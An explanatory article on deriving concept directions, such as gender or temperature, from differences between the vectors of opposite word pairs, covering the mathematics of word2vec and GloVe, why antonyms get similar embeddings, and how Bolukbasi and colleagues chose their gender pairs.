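# Building concept directions from opposite word pairs: what word embeddings teach about language models

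## Word vectors, opposites and directions

A concept direction is a line through a space of vectors along which some property, such as gender, kindness or temperature, should vary. Words or texts with more of the property should lie further along the line one way, and those with more of its opposite further the other way. Researchers use these directions to measure what a language model represents and sometimes to change it. The simplest way to find one is to subtract the vector of a word from the vector of its opposite. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) built a gender direction from pairs such as *she*–*he*, then used it to remove gender stereotypes from a set of word vectors.

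### How a word gets a vector

A vector is a list of numbers, which can also be seen as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A word embedding is a table that gives each word a vector. The idea goes back to linguists of the 1950s, including Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth, who held that words with similar surroundings have similar meanings. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate it with *ongchoi* (water spinach), a word most English readers have never seen. Someone who reads that ongchoi is delicious with garlic, superb over rice and good with salty sauces will correctly guess that it is a leafy green, because spinach and chard appear in the same contexts.

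The program word2vec, which came out of Google in 2013, makes this kind of guess by arithmetic. Its best-known variant is skip-gram with negative sampling, which Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, introduced. Every word starts with two random vectors, one for when it stands in the middle of a stretch of text (call it w) and one for when it appears as a neighbour (call it c). The program then moves through a large corpus. At each word it takes a real neighbour and a handful of random "noise" words with neighbour vectors n₁, n₂ and so on, and adjusts the vectors to increase

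log σ(c · w) + log σ(−n₁ · w) + log σ(−n₂ · w) + …

The inner product c · w is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, so σ(c · w) can serve as the probability that the two words are real neighbours. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the text contains "apricot jam", so training moves the vector for *apricot* a little towards the neighbour vector of *jam* and a little away from those of *Tolstoy* and *matrix*. The step is bigger when the current prediction is worse. After training, users commonly keep the w vectors and discard the c vectors, though some add each word's two vectors together.

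Two words can end up with similar vectors without occurring together, as long as they keep being pulled towards the same neighbours. Opposites tend to get similar vectors for this reason, because they fit into much the same sentences.

Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, start from counts. They tally how often each word occurs near each other word in the whole corpus, and then fit vectors to the logarithms of the counts. Their motivating example is *ice* and *steam*. In a corpus of six billion words, *solid* is 8.9 times as likely to occur near *ice* as near *steam*, and *gas* only 0.085 times as likely. For *water*, which goes with both, the ratio is 1.36, and for *fashion*, which goes with neither, it is 0.96. The ratio picks out what separates the two words and ignores what they share. GloVe builds this into the geometry. Up to a constant for each pair of words, it aims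 at

(ice − steam) · k = log [ P(k | ice) / P(k | steam) ]

for every context word k. That gives about +2.2 for *solid*, −2.5 for *gas*, and something near zero for *water* and *fashion*. So in GloVe the difference between two word vectors is, by design, a record of which contexts favour one word over the other. This is probably the clearest reason to expect that subtracting opposites will yield anything useful.

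Embeddings usually have between 50 and 1,000 dimensions, each a column of the table, and Jurafsky and Martin note that these dimensions have no clear interpretation. There is no gender column, for example. If the table records gender at all, it does so in some combination of columns, and a concept direction is an attempt to find that combination.

### Hidden states

A word embedding gives each word one vector, regardless of the sentence it appears in. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual example of "bank". A person can withdraw money from a bank or sit on the bank of a river, but a fixed table has only one vector for both meanings. Language models also start by looking up a vector for each token (a word or a piece of one) in a table, but they avoid this limitation by passing the vector through a stack of layers, each of which recomputes it using the surrounding text. The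 vector for one token at one layer is commonly called a hidden state or, as in course material from Northeastern University, an activation vector. Each occurrence of a word in a text has its own hidden state at every layer.

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured how much a word's vector changes with context in three early models, ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. Two occurrences of the same word had more similar vectors than two different words did, but the similarity fell in the upper layers. On average, a single fixed vector per word could explain less than 5% of the variance among that word's hidden states. The exact figure may not hold for current models. A single vector for *kind* taken from a language model could therefore be misleading, because the vector depends heavily on the sentence and the layer.

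Tokenization is a smaller problem. Luisto (2026), in *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections*, wanted one context-free vector per word from BERT's input table, so he could use only the 4,783 of 9,405 words that BERT treats as single tokens.

### Measuring with vectors

The inner product is already a measure of similarity, since it is large when two vectors have large entries in the same places. But it also rewards sheer length, and in simple count-based tables common words have longer vectors than rare ones. The usual remedy is to divide by the lengths:

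cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Jurafsky and Martin use raw counts for three context words and get a cosine of 0.996 between *digital* and *information* and 0.018 between *cherry* and *information*. Many people, including Bolukbasi and colleagues, first rescale every vector to length 1, which makes the cosine equal to the inner product.

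The pair difference is the vector of one word of a pair minus the vector of the other. For unit vectors its length follows from the cosine alone:

‖u − v‖² = u · u − 2 u · v + v · v = 2 − 2 cos(u, v)

Suppose the vectors for *hot* and *cold* have unit length and a cosine of 0.8. Their difference then has a squared length of 0.4, so its length is 0.63. For two perpendicular unit vectors, the length would be 1.41. The difference between the vectors of two similar words is thus fairly short, and anything we learn about the concept has to come from it.

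An invented example in two dimensions shows what subtraction does. Let *hot* be (0.949, 0.316) and *cold* be (0.949, −0.316). Both have length 1, up to rounding, and their cosine is 0.8. The large first entry represents everything the words share, such as being adjectives and going with weather, food and water. Subtracting *cold* from *hot* cancels this shared part and gives (0, 0.632). Dividing by the length gives (0, 1), a unit vector that can serve as a temperature direction.

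A word's score on this direction, called its projection, is the inner product of its vector with the direction. *Hot* scores 0.316 and *cold* scores −0.316, and a word such as *lukewarm* would ideally score somewhere between. For a single pair of unit vectors, the two scores are always equal and opposite because of how the direction is constructed, so evidence that it measures temperature has to come from words outside the pair. For example, when Bolukbasi and colleagues projected occupations onto the difference between *she* and *he*, *homemaker* and *nurse* were among the words furthest towards *she*, and *maestro* and *skipper* were among those furthest towards *he*.

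Real word vectors are much less tidy than the invented ones. *Hot* also means spicy and stolen, *cold* is also an illness, and these other meanings do not cancel when one vector is subtracted from the other.

### King − man + woman

People began to take differences between word vectors seriously because of a pattern that Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) reported in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*. They found that subtracting the vector for *man* from *king* and adding *woman* gives a result very close to *queen*, so *king* − *man* is roughly the same vector as *queen* − *woman*. They proposed that all pairs of words in the same relation differ by about the same offset, and they found this for singular and plural too. For example, *apple* − *apples* is close to *car* − *cars*. Their vectors came from the input table of a recurrent neural language model, an older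 design, and not from word2vec. On 8,000 questions about grammatical forms, such as "good is to better as rough is to what?", their best vectors gave the right word 39.6% of the time, compared with a small fraction of one percent for guessing.

*Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced a bigger test later the same year. Its 19,544 questions include a man–woman category (*brother*–*sister*) and one called "Opposite". The sample pairs for "Opposite" are *possibly*–*impossibly* and *ethical*–*unethical*, so it tests negative prefixes more than opposites like *hot* and *cold*. GloVe later scored 75% on the whole set.

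The standard analogy search excludes the three words in the question before it looks for the nearest neighbour. Jurafsky and Martin point out that without this step, the nearest word is usually one of those three or a variant of it. For example, the search for what is to *potato* as *red* is to *cherry* returns *potato* or *potatoes* instead of *brown*. If the vectors for *man* and *woman* are similar, the difference between them is short, so adding it to *king* gives a vector that is still close to *king*. Jurafsky and Martin also note that the method works well for frequent words and some relations, such as countries and capitals, but less well for others. The famous *king* example therefore suggests that the difference points in roughly the right direction, but it does not show that every male–female pair differs by the same vector.

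### Principal component analysis

Different word pairs give different directions, so we need a way to find what a set of vectors has in common or how it varies. The two standard tools are the mean and principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most.

PCA usually starts by subtracting the average of all the vectors from each one. It then finds the top principal component, the unit vector g that maximises the sum of the squared projections of the centred points. The second component is the direction perpendicular to the first that maximises the same sum, and so on. PCA also gives the share of the total variation that each component accounts for. In the skip-gram paper, Mikolov and colleagues used PCA to plot 1,000-dimensional vectors of countries and capitals in two dimensions. The sign of a component is arbitrary because g and −g give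 the same sum, so someone has to check which end is which.

The first step of PCA, subtracting the mean, is easy to overlook and can change the result completely. For example, the vectors (4, 0), (4, 1) and (4, −1) have mean (4, 0). After centring, they differ only in the second entry, so the top component is the second axis, which accounts for all the variation. Without centring, the top component is the first axis, which accounts for 96% of the total sum of squares. Centring removes what the vectors share, which in the case of pair differences may be the concept itself.

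### Kinds of opposites

People use "opposite" for several relations in everyday speech. The linguist Lynne Murphy, whom Luisto quotes, defines antonyms as words that "have all of the same contextually relevant properties but one". Such pairs are close to what is needed to build a concept direction, since subtracting one word's vector from the other's should cancel the shared properties and leave the one that differs. But the kind of property that differs can vary from pair to pair.

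*Hot* and *cold* are gradable opposites. They lie towards the ends of a scale that includes *warm* and *cool*, and something can be neither hot nor cold. An intermediate projection can therefore naturally be read as an intermediate degree. *Dead* and *alive* are complementary opposites, since anything that can live is either one or the other. If *hospital* projects halfway between them, its position reflects the words it appears with, not a degree of being alive.

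*Buy* and *sell* are converses, which describe the same event from opposite sides. Whenever Ann buys a car from Bob, Bob sells it to Ann. The words differ in which side they describe the event from, and it is hard to say what it would mean for a third word to have more or less of that quality. A direction built from such a pair may exist in the embedding space without measuring a property worth scoring.

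Bolukbasi and colleagues describe definitional pairs, such as *she*–*he* or *mother*–*father*, as pairs "whose definitions differ mainly in gender". Few people would call *mother* the opposite of *father* in the way that *hot* is the opposite of *cold*, because the words differ in one feature rather than marking the ends of a scale. Jurafsky and Martin describe an old notation in which *hen* is +female, +chicken, +adult and *rooster* is −female, +chicken, +adult, so subtracting one from the other leaves only the sex. Word pairs rarely isolate a feature this well, and the 2016 gender direction came from pairs of this kind. But someone who wants a direction for kindness or honesty will mostly have gradable pairs to work with.

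Opposite word pairs do not yield a general direction of oppositeness. In *Antonym-Synonym Classification Based on New Sub-space Embeddings*, Ali, Sun and colleagues (2019) explain why it could not be a constant offset. If *a* is the opposite of *b*, then *b* is the opposite of *a*. An offset r that led from each word to its opposite would have to satisfy both a + r = b and b + r = a, and adding the two equations gives r = 0. This problem does not arise if all the pairs come from one concept and are in the same order, for example with the hot word always first. The offset then represents heat rather than opposition.

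### From pairs to a direction

To build a concept direction, a researcher picks a concept and a list of word pairs (a₁, b₁), (a₂, b₂) and so on, with the a words at one pole and the b words at the other. They combine the differences between the paired words' vectors into one unit vector g, and check that g tracks the concept on words they did not use to build it. They can then project new vectors onto g to score them, or subtract the part of a vector that lies along g to remove the concept. In a language model, they can also add a multiple of g to the hidden states to push the output towards one pole.

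Contrastive methods for language models work the same way, but use pairs of prompts instead of pairs of words. One prompt might ask for a kind reply and the other, otherwise identical, for a cruel one. The experimenter runs the model on both, takes the hidden states at a chosen layer and token, and subtracts one from the other. Lecture slides from UMass list one such method, Contrastive Activation Addition, which researchers have used to steer Meta's Llama 2. Prompts give each word a context, which can show whether *cold* means an illness or a temperature, but the subtraction also captures any unintended differences between the two prompts.

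## Why opposites get similar vectors

Word embeddings rely on the distributional hypothesis, the idea that words with similar surroundings have similar meanings. This works well for *spinach* and *chard* but less well for opposites such as *hot* and *cold*, which both describe water, weather, soup and hands. Someone who knew the two words only from lists of their neighbours would probably take them for near-synonyms. They would be partly right, since both words describe temperature, but would miss that the temperatures are opposite, which is the difference that matters most in practice.

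### Shared slots and shared sentences

Charles and Miller (1989) concluded in *Contexts of antonymous adjectives* that people learn to associate opposites because the two words often occur in the same sentence, not because one can replace the other. If we replace *hot* with *cold* in "The soup is hot", the sentence stays grammatical and plausible, though its meaning flips. But when Charles and Miller removed an adjective from a sentence, most people did not confuse the missing word with its opposite, as Mohammad, Dorr and colleagues (2013) recount in *Computing Lexical Contrast*.

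Opposites can get similar vectors even when a reader could tell them apart from context, because word2vec uses much less of the sentence than a reader does. A reader can tell that the missing word in "She blew on the soup because it was too ___" is *hot*. Word2vec treats each neighbouring word separately, and *soup*, *because* and *too* also appear near *cold*. Only *blew* favours *hot*, and only slightly, because it also appears near *cold* in sentences about wind.

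Later work has confirmed that opposites often occur in the same sentence. In 1991 John Justeson and Slava Katz found this pattern in 57 pairs of adjectives, and found that opposites tend to occur in parallel constructions. Mohammad and colleagues then took 1,358 contrasting pairs from WordNet, a lexical database, and counted how often the two words fell within five words of each other in the British National Corpus. They measured pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of how many times more often two words occur together than they would by chance. PMI averaged 1.47 for the contrasting pairs, 0.41 for synonyms and 0.03 for random pairs. But occurring together is not enough to identify an opposite, because on average 3,559 other words had a higher PMI with a given word than its opposite did.

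The largest recent check, *On the Distinctive Co-occurrence Characteristics of Antonymy* (Cao, Yamada and Tokunaga, 2025), used 17.7 million sentences of American English. It scored each word pair with a statistic that grows with the evidence that the two words share sentences more often than expected by chance. For adjectives, the average score was 2,309 for antonyms, 120 for synonyms and 9 for unrelated words. *Man*–*woman* was one of two noun pairs that scored above 100,000. Antonyms also appeared closer together than other pairs, and the more frequent word tended slightly to come first.

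When opposites appear together, their vectors become more alike because they share most of the surrounding words. In "hot and cold water", *water* is near both *hot* and *cold*, and so is nearly every other word within a few words of the phrase.

Language models predict a word's antonym better than they predict words related to it in other ways. Cao and colleagues warn that a model might do this simply by exploiting how often opposites occur together. So when a model continues "hot and" with "cold", that is little evidence that it represents temperature along a line.

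### What the difference between two vectors records

GloVe is designed to fit differences between word vectors to ratios of probabilities. Word2vec's training objective contains no such ratio, but *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (Levy and Goldberg, 2014) shows that the objective's best solution does.

Let #(w, c) be the number of times that c occurs as a neighbour of w, and let #(w) and #(c) be the total counts of each. Let |D| be the number of word–neighbour pairs in the whole corpus and k the number of noise words that the program draws for each real neighbour. Write x for the inner product w · c. If we collect every term of the training objective that contains x, we get

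#(w, c) · log σ(x) + k · #(w) · #(c) / |D| · log σ(−x)

The real occurrences of c near w push x up, and the noise draws push it down. The two balance where the derivative is zero:

#(w, c) · σ(−x) = k · #(w) · #(c) / |D| · σ(x)

Since σ(x) / σ(−x) = eˣ, this gives

eˣ = [#(w, c) · |D|] / [#(w) · #(c)] · 1/k

and taking logarithms gives

w · c = PMI(w, c) − log k

So the inner product of a word vector and a neighbour vector is the PMI of the two words, minus a constant. We can also write PMI(w, c) as log [p(c | w) / p(c)], where p(c | w) is the share of w's neighbours that are c, and p(c) is the share of c among all neighbours. For two words a and b, subtraction then removes everything that does not depend on which of the two words we started from:

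(a − b) · c = log [p(c | a) / p(c | b)]

Both k and p(c) cancel. The derivation leaves out that, in practice, word2vec raises the counts to the power ¾ before it draws noise words. This replaces p(c) with another quantity that depends only on c, so it cancels too and the result is the same.

Some invented numbers show what this means for *hot* and *cold*.

| Neighbour c | Share of *hot*'s neighbours | Share of *cold*'s neighbours | (hot − cold) · c |
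|---|---|---|---|
| *water* | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0 |
| *summer* | 0.004 | 0.001 | ln 4 ≈ 1.39 |
| *winter* | 0.0005 | 0.003 | ln (1/6) ≈ −1.79 |
| *sauce* | 0.002 | 0.0005 | ln 4 ≈ 1.39 |
| *flu* | 0.0001 | 0.002 | ln (1/20) ≈ −3.00 |

*Water* is the most common neighbour of both *hot* and *cold*, and it contributes nothing to the difference between them. Most other words contribute little, because they are about as likely to occur near *hot* as near *cold*. The difference vector therefore has a small inner product with most neighbour vectors. If those neighbour vectors spread over all the dimensions of the space, the difference vector must be short, so *hot* and *cold* must be close together.

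The few words that do distinguish the two make up nearly all of the difference. *Summer* and *winter* are the kind we hoped for, but *sauce*, which comes from the spicy sense of *hot*, counts as much as *summer*, and *flu* counts more than either. The formula does not distinguish contexts about temperature from contexts that separate the two words for other reasons.

One of the discriminating contexts is the opposite word. *Cold* often occurs near *hot*, and probably less often near another *cold*. If so, the formula gives the neighbour vector of *cold* a positive inner product with *hot* − *cold*, as if *cold* were associated with heat. This doesn't directly affect people who discard the neighbour vectors, but it is a reason for caution about adding each word's two vectors together.

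The formula also doesn't quite match how people use concept directions. To score *sauna* for temperature, they take the inner product of *hot* − *cold* with the word vector of *sauna*, but the derivation only covers inner products with neighbour vectors. Extending it to word vectors requires that words with similar neighbours have similar word vectors. That is very plausible and seems to hold in practice, but Levy and Goldberg note that they know of no formal proof.

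### Where the approximation fails

The derivation assumes that each inner product can take its own best value independently of the others, which is only possible if the vectors have enough dimensions. Levy and Goldberg trained vectors of at most 1,000 dimensions on English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 189,533 words, so not every inner product could reach its best value. An error on a frequent combination of words adds more to the training loss than an error on a rare one, so the formula should be most accurate for common contexts.

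They also measured how far real training fell short of the theoretical optimum. With one noise word per neighbour, the objective was 31.4% from the optimum at 100 dimensions and 7.4% at 1,000. With fifteen noise words, the gap was 7.8% at 100 dimensions and 6.0% at 1,000. These percentages describe the objective as a whole, so the error for any particular pair of words could be much larger or smaller.

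Rare contexts cause a different problem. If *frostbite* never occurs near *hot* in the corpus, its PMI with *hot* is log 0, or minus infinity. Training cannot reach that value, so it stops at some negative number that depends on the settings and the length of the run. Yet a word that occurs with only one of two opposites ought to be among the most informative. Small counts are also unreliable. Four occurrences against one give the same log ratio, 1.39, as 4,000 against 1,000, but the first could easily be due to chance.

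### How similar opposites are

Mohammad and colleagues measured how similar the contexts of two words were, using the same pairs as for their co-occurrence counts. Opposites had slightly more similar contexts than synonyms, which ought to be the most similar words of all. The average similarity was 0.064 for opposites, 0.056 for synonyms and 0.036 for random pairs, though the spread within each group was about as large as its average.

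In experiments with skip-gram vectors, synonyms tended to have slightly higher cosine similarity than antonyms. Nguyen, Schulte im Walde and Vu (2016), in *Integrating Distributional Lexical Contrast into Word Embeddings for Antonym-Synonym Distinction*, trained 500-dimensional vectors on 14.5 billion words of web text and tested how well cosine similarity alone separated 2,100 synonym and antonym pairs. Their score can be read as the probability that a random synonym pair has a higher cosine than a random antonym pair, so 0.5 is chance. They got 0.64 for adjectives, 0.66 for nouns and 0.65 for verbs. Pham, Lazaridou and Baroni (2015), in *A Multitask Objective to Inject Lexical Contrast into Distributional Semantics*, got 0.62 on a different set of adjectives.

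The disagreement about whether synonyms or opposites are closer may come from the choice of synonyms. Mohammad and colleagues took the most frequent synonym that WordNet listed for one word of each contrasting pair, which produced pairs as loose as *agitation*–*ferment*. Either way, the gap is too small to help much in telling whether a single pair is synonyms or opposites.

The overlap persists in newer embeddings. Luisto took synonyms and antonyms from a standard dataset compiled in Stuttgart and looked up their vectors in word2vec, GloVe, BERT's input table and two of OpenAI's text-embedding-3 models. When he plotted the cosines, synonyms and antonyms had much the same distribution. As controls, he paired the same words at random, and the two shuffled sets also resembled each other.

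Questions from the GRE, an American admissions exam for graduate school, show how badly similarity can mislead. Each question gives a word and asks which of five candidates contrasts with it most. Ono, Miwa and Sasaki (2015), in *Word Embedding-based Antonym Detection using Thesauri and Distributional Information*, always chose the candidate whose vector was least similar to the given word's. With vectors trained only on Wikipedia, they scored 0.07, where random guessing would score about 0.2, so the least similar candidate was evidently seldom the right answer.

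People judge opposites differently from embeddings. Fodor, De Deyne and Suzuki (2023) found in *The Importance of Context in the Evaluation of Word Embeddings* that embeddings matched human similarity ratings reasonably well overall but could not account for the ratings of antonyms. Giving transformer models additional context improved the fit significantly.

Opposites still differ in some of their contexts. *Uncovering Distributional Differences between Synonyms and Antonyms in a Word Space Model* (Scheible, Schulte im Walde and Springorum, 2013) showed that even a simple count-based model can separate synonym pairs from antonym pairs if it uses suitable features. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the difference in contexts with *formal* and *informal*. *Conception* occurs with *formal* and its synonyms but not with *informal*, *rumor* occurs only with *informal* and its synonyms, and *issue*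 occurs with all of them. Cosine similarity sums over all context words, so the many shared words like *issue* outweigh the few distinctive ones like *rumor*. Subtracting one opposite's vector from the other's removes the shared words before this sum is taken.

### Is there a direction for being opposite?

No constant offset can lead from every word to its opposite, but differences such as *hot* − *cold* and *formal* − *informal* might still share something that differences between synonyms lack. Luisto tested this by training classifiers to tell antonym pairs from synonym pairs using only the difference vector. In one split of the data, no word occurs in both the training and test pairs.

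A linear classifier did no better than chance, with an accuracy between 0.49 and 0.52 for four of the five models and 0.47 for BERT. A small neural network reached 0.64 to 0.85, lowest for GloVe and word2vec and highest for text-embedding-3-large.

A linear classifier could hardly have succeeded at this test whatever the vectors looked like, so its failure is weak evidence that no straight line in the space corresponds to oppositeness. Such a classifier gives each difference d a score v · d + t, and calls the pair antonyms if the score is positive. Swapping the two words turns d into −d. To classify a synonym pair correctly in both orders, v · d + t and −v · d + t must both be negative. They add up to 2t, so t must be negative. By the same reasoning, classifying an antonym pair correctly in both orders requires a positive t, so no linear classifier can do both.

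Suppose we trained logistic regression, a standard linear method, on data that contained every pair in both orders. A rule with the vector v would fit exactly as well as the same rule with −v. Since the loss function is convex, the average of the two, v = 0, would fit at least as well as either. The best rule would therefore ignore the word vectors and always guess the more common class. Its accuracy would be about 0.5 on the Stuttgart data, which have about as many antonyms as synonyms.

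I think the objection succeeds — as long as the order of the words within each pair follows no rule.

In that case, we should expect an accuracy near 0.5 from any embedding, so that result is almost no evidence about the geometry. The neural network avoids this problem because it can compute quantities that don't change when the words are swapped, such as the absolute value of v · d. A fairer linear test would use such quantities as inputs, for example the square of each entry of the difference.

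Pham and colleagues avoided this problem by looking for a matrix that would act like the word "not" and turn any adjective's vector into its antonym's. A matrix can in principle do this in both directions, as a mirror swaps left and right. They fitted one to about 4,000 antonym pairs with skip-gram vectors, holding out a tenth of the pairs at a time. For the held-out pairs, the closest of 10,000 adjectives to the matrix's output was the correct antonym only 2% of the time. The fitted matrix was close to the identity, which leaves every vector unchanged, so the nearest neighbour of "not good" was typically *good*. Opposites share most of their contexts, so their vectors are similar and a matrix that barely changes them fits well.

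Nonlinear methods do better. Samenko, Tikhonov and Yamshchikov (2020), in *Intuitive Contrasting Map for Antonym Embeddings*, trained a network to map word vectors into a smaller space where synonyms lie close together and antonyms far apart. They tested it on 14,788 pairs whose words did not occur in the training data. A classifier using the original vectors got 65% to 73% of these pairs right, depending on the embedding, and one using the new vectors got 75% to 88%. Some of the errors were arguably mistakes in the dataset, which listed *mother* and *father*, for instance, as synonyms, while the network placed them far apart.

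Ordinary embeddings therefore contain information that helps to separate the two kinds of pair, but it may not all concern the relation between the words. Some words, such as gradable adjectives, may be more likely to appear in a list of antonyms, and a classifier could learn to recognise them. Luisto made his shuffled pairs because of this worry. The task is certainly easier when training and test pairs share words. For one of the best classifiers, presented in *Antonym vs Synonym Distinction using InterlaCed Encoder NETworks (ICE-NET)* (Ali, Hu and colleagues, 2024), Luisto lists an overall score of 0.90 with shared words and 0.79 without.

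Luisto's main finding was a pattern that appeared when he plotted the differences for real and shuffled pairs together using UMAP, a nonlinear method for drawing high-dimensional points on a plane. The points formed a loop that he calls a swirl, with the antonyms mostly separate from the shuffled antonyms and the synonyms mostly separate from the shuffled synonyms. The swirl appeared with every embedding he tried, but vanished when he used cosine instead of Euclidean distance, or joined the two vectors end to end instead of subtracting them. He has no explanation for it. The small network's accuracy rose to between 0.85 and 0.97 on the plotted points, but these figures are not comparable with those of ordinary classifiers because UMAP had also processed the test pairs, though without their labels.

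Opposites differ on only a few dimensions of meaning, and Xie and Zeng, whom Luisto quotes, suggest that these dimensions vary from one pair to another. Their hypothesis fits the results above well, and it would still allow a direction for temperature or formality.

### Pushing opposites apart

The closeness of opposites is a problem for anyone who wants to find synonyms. A search engine that treats *safe* and *dangerous* as equivalent can return the opposite of what the user wanted. The usual fix is to take lists of synonyms and antonyms from a thesaurus, then move the vectors of synonyms closer together and those of antonyms further apart.

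Counter-fitting, which Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, adjusts finished vectors by minimising a sum of three terms. One pushes listed antonyms apart, another pulls listed synonyms together, and the third keeps each word at about its original distance from its neighbours to preserve the rest of the space. The procedure takes less than two minutes on a laptop. Its successor, Attract-Repel, which Mrkšić, Vulić and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints*, also compares each listed pair with other words as negative examples. It moves the vectors only if a negative example is in the wrong place relative to the pair.

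Other repairs act during training. Pham and colleagues add a penalty to the skip-gram objective for each word w with a listed synonym s and antonym a:

max(0, Δ − cos(w, s) + cos(w, a))

The penalty disappears once the synonym is closer than the antonym by a margin of Δ. Nguyen and colleagues apply a similar contrast separately to every context in which a word occurs. This raised their score for separating antonyms from synonyms from 0.64 to 0.90 for adjectives, from 0.66 to 0.72 for nouns and from 0.65 to 0.81 for verbs. On the GRE questions, adding thesaurus information raised Ono and colleagues' score from 0.07 to 0.89.

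Much of the improvement depends on the thesaurus containing the test words. Pham and colleagues' method raised the score from 0.62 to 0.78, but only to 0.66 when they removed the test words from the lists and trained again.

Recent models still give opposites similar vectors. In *Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Tosun, Ezerceli and colleagues (2026) built a synonym resource from 15 million Turkish terms and found that raising the cosine similarity threshold often failed to exclude antonyms. Leaving the vectors unchanged, they trained a separate classifier on 843,000 labelled pairs to filter out antonyms and words that were related but not synonymous.

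The closeness of opposites' vectors helps when subtracting one from the other. *Hot* and *Tuesday* have very different neighbours, so nearly every word in the vocabulary would contribute to *hot* − *Tuesday*, and temperature would be a small part of the result. In *hot* − *cold*, most of those contributions cancel. However, noise more easily obscures a short difference, and closeness is one of several things to weigh when choosing pairs.

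Repaired vectors therefore do not necessarily give better concept directions. The repair makes the difference between opposites longer, but the extra length comes from a thesaurus and a penalty term, so the difference no longer reflects only which contexts favour which word. Pham and colleagues plotted twenty adjectives of size and weight before and after their repair. Before, *light* was close to *heavy* and *narrow* was close to *wide*. Afterwards, the words for large amounts formed one group and the words for small amounts another. This grouping is useful for finding a general direction for size, but it may make weight and width harder to measure separately.

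## Choosing the word pairs

Building a concept direction starts with choosing words for its two poles. These words alone define the concept in the calculation. If the words for kindness are also more pleasant, more frequent or more old-fashioned than their opposites, the direction will measure a mixture of kindness and these other differences.

### The ten gender pairs

Bolukbasi and colleagues used ten pairs, mostly pronouns and everyday words for people. To check the pairs, they asked American crowdworkers for words that are gendered by definition, such as *waitress* and *menswear*, and words that fit a gender stereotype, such as *sewing* and *football*. They kept the 50 female and 50 male words of each kind that workers suggested most often, then used each pair to sort these words as female or male. With *she*–*he*, for example, a word counted as female if its vector was closer to *she*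 than to *he*.

| Pair | Definitional words sorted correctly | Stereotypical words sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| *she*–*he* | 92% | 89% |
| *her*–*his* | 84% | 87% |
| *woman*–*man* | 90% | 83% |
| *Mary*–*John* | 75% | 87% |
| *herself*–*himself* | 93% | 89% |
| *daughter*–*son* | 93% | 91% |
| *mother*–*father* | 91% | 85% |
| *gal*–*guy* | 85% | 85% |
| *girl*–*boy* | 90% | 86% |
| *female*–*male* | 84% | 75% |

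For unit vectors, w · she is larger than w · he exactly when w · (she − he) is positive. The test therefore measures how well the direction from a single pair separates female words from male ones, with zero as the dividing line. Guessing would score 50%. With 100 words, a score of 90% has a standard error of about three percentage points, so the difference between 92% and 93% is too small to distinguish from chance. The 17-point difference between *she*–*he* and *Mary*–*John* on definitional words is much harder to attribute to chance.

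*Mary*–*John* does better on stereotypes than on definitions, perhaps because names appear more often in stories about what people do than in discussions of what words mean. *Female*–*male*, which seems the most literal pair, has the lowest score on stereotypes. Bolukbasi and colleagues noticed that *male* falls on the female side of their gender direction, though less far than *female* does. They speculate that phrases like "male nurse" cause this. Writers tend to mention that someone is male when readers would otherwise assume a woman, which puts *male* next to stereotypically female words.

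All ten pairs sort stereotypes well above chance, which is a problem for anyone who wants a direction for gender alone. Although *she* and *he* differ only in gender by definition, their vectors also reflect differences in what people write about women and men.

When Bolukbasi and colleagues needed a single pair, they chose *she*–*he* because both words are very frequent and have few other senses, whereas *man* can also mean humankind. Based on the table, *daughter*–*son* or *herself*–*himself* would have been equally good choices.

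### Why the differences are not parallel

Gender pairs don't all have the same difference, so one pair isn't enough. They would if *grandmother* were simply *wise* plus *gal*, and *grandfather* were *wise* plus *guy*, because subtracting *grandfather* from *grandmother* would then leave *gal* − *guy*. Bolukbasi and colleagues offer this picture as a caricature and give three reasons why real pairs differ from it.

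First, each pair has associations of its own. *Babysit* is much closer to *grandmother* than to *grandfather*, and the gap is larger than for other gender pairs. Second, words have several senses. People man a station, exclaim "oh man!" and grandfather a regulation, but they don't woman a station or grandmother a regulation. Third, any corpus is finite, so the word counts are noisy.

A simple model shows how much these things matter. Let g be the true concept direction, and write the difference for pair i as

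dᵢ = αg + rᵢ

where α is the length of the shared part and rᵢ is whatever is peculiar to that pair. Suppose that the rᵢ all have length ρ and are perpendicular to g and to one another. The cosine between any two differences is then

α² / (α² + ρ²)

If the part that two word-pair differences share is as long as the part unique to each, the cosine between them is only 0.5. So differences can be far from parallel and still share a component, which is why it helps to use several pairs.

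Adding more pairs helps only if the parts peculiar to each pair differ. For example, a kindness direction might be built from *kind*–*cruel*, *gentle*–*harsh* and *generous*–*stingy*. In all three pairs, the first word is also more flattering, so flattery behaves like part of g, and adding more pairs like these will not remove it. A pair such as *lenient*–*strict*, where the softer word is not clearly the compliment, would help more.

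### Antonym lists and nearest neighbours

Most concepts have no ready-made set like the gender pairs. For *SemAxis* (2018), An, Kwak and Ahn took antonyms from ConceptNet, a public database of relations between concepts. They removed phrases, words from other languages and pairs that duplicated each other through synonyms. They then had crowdworkers check whether the words in each remaining pair were opposites, which eliminated entries such as *5*–*3* and *have*–*has*. Finally, they dropped pairs missing from the Google News vectors and pairs whose directions were too similar (cosine above 0.4). This left 732 pairs, each with its own direction.

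The average absolute cosine between two of these directions was 0.062. Random directions in 300 dimensions would give about 0.046, so the directions have very little in common. This agrees with the earlier finding that there is no general direction for being opposite.

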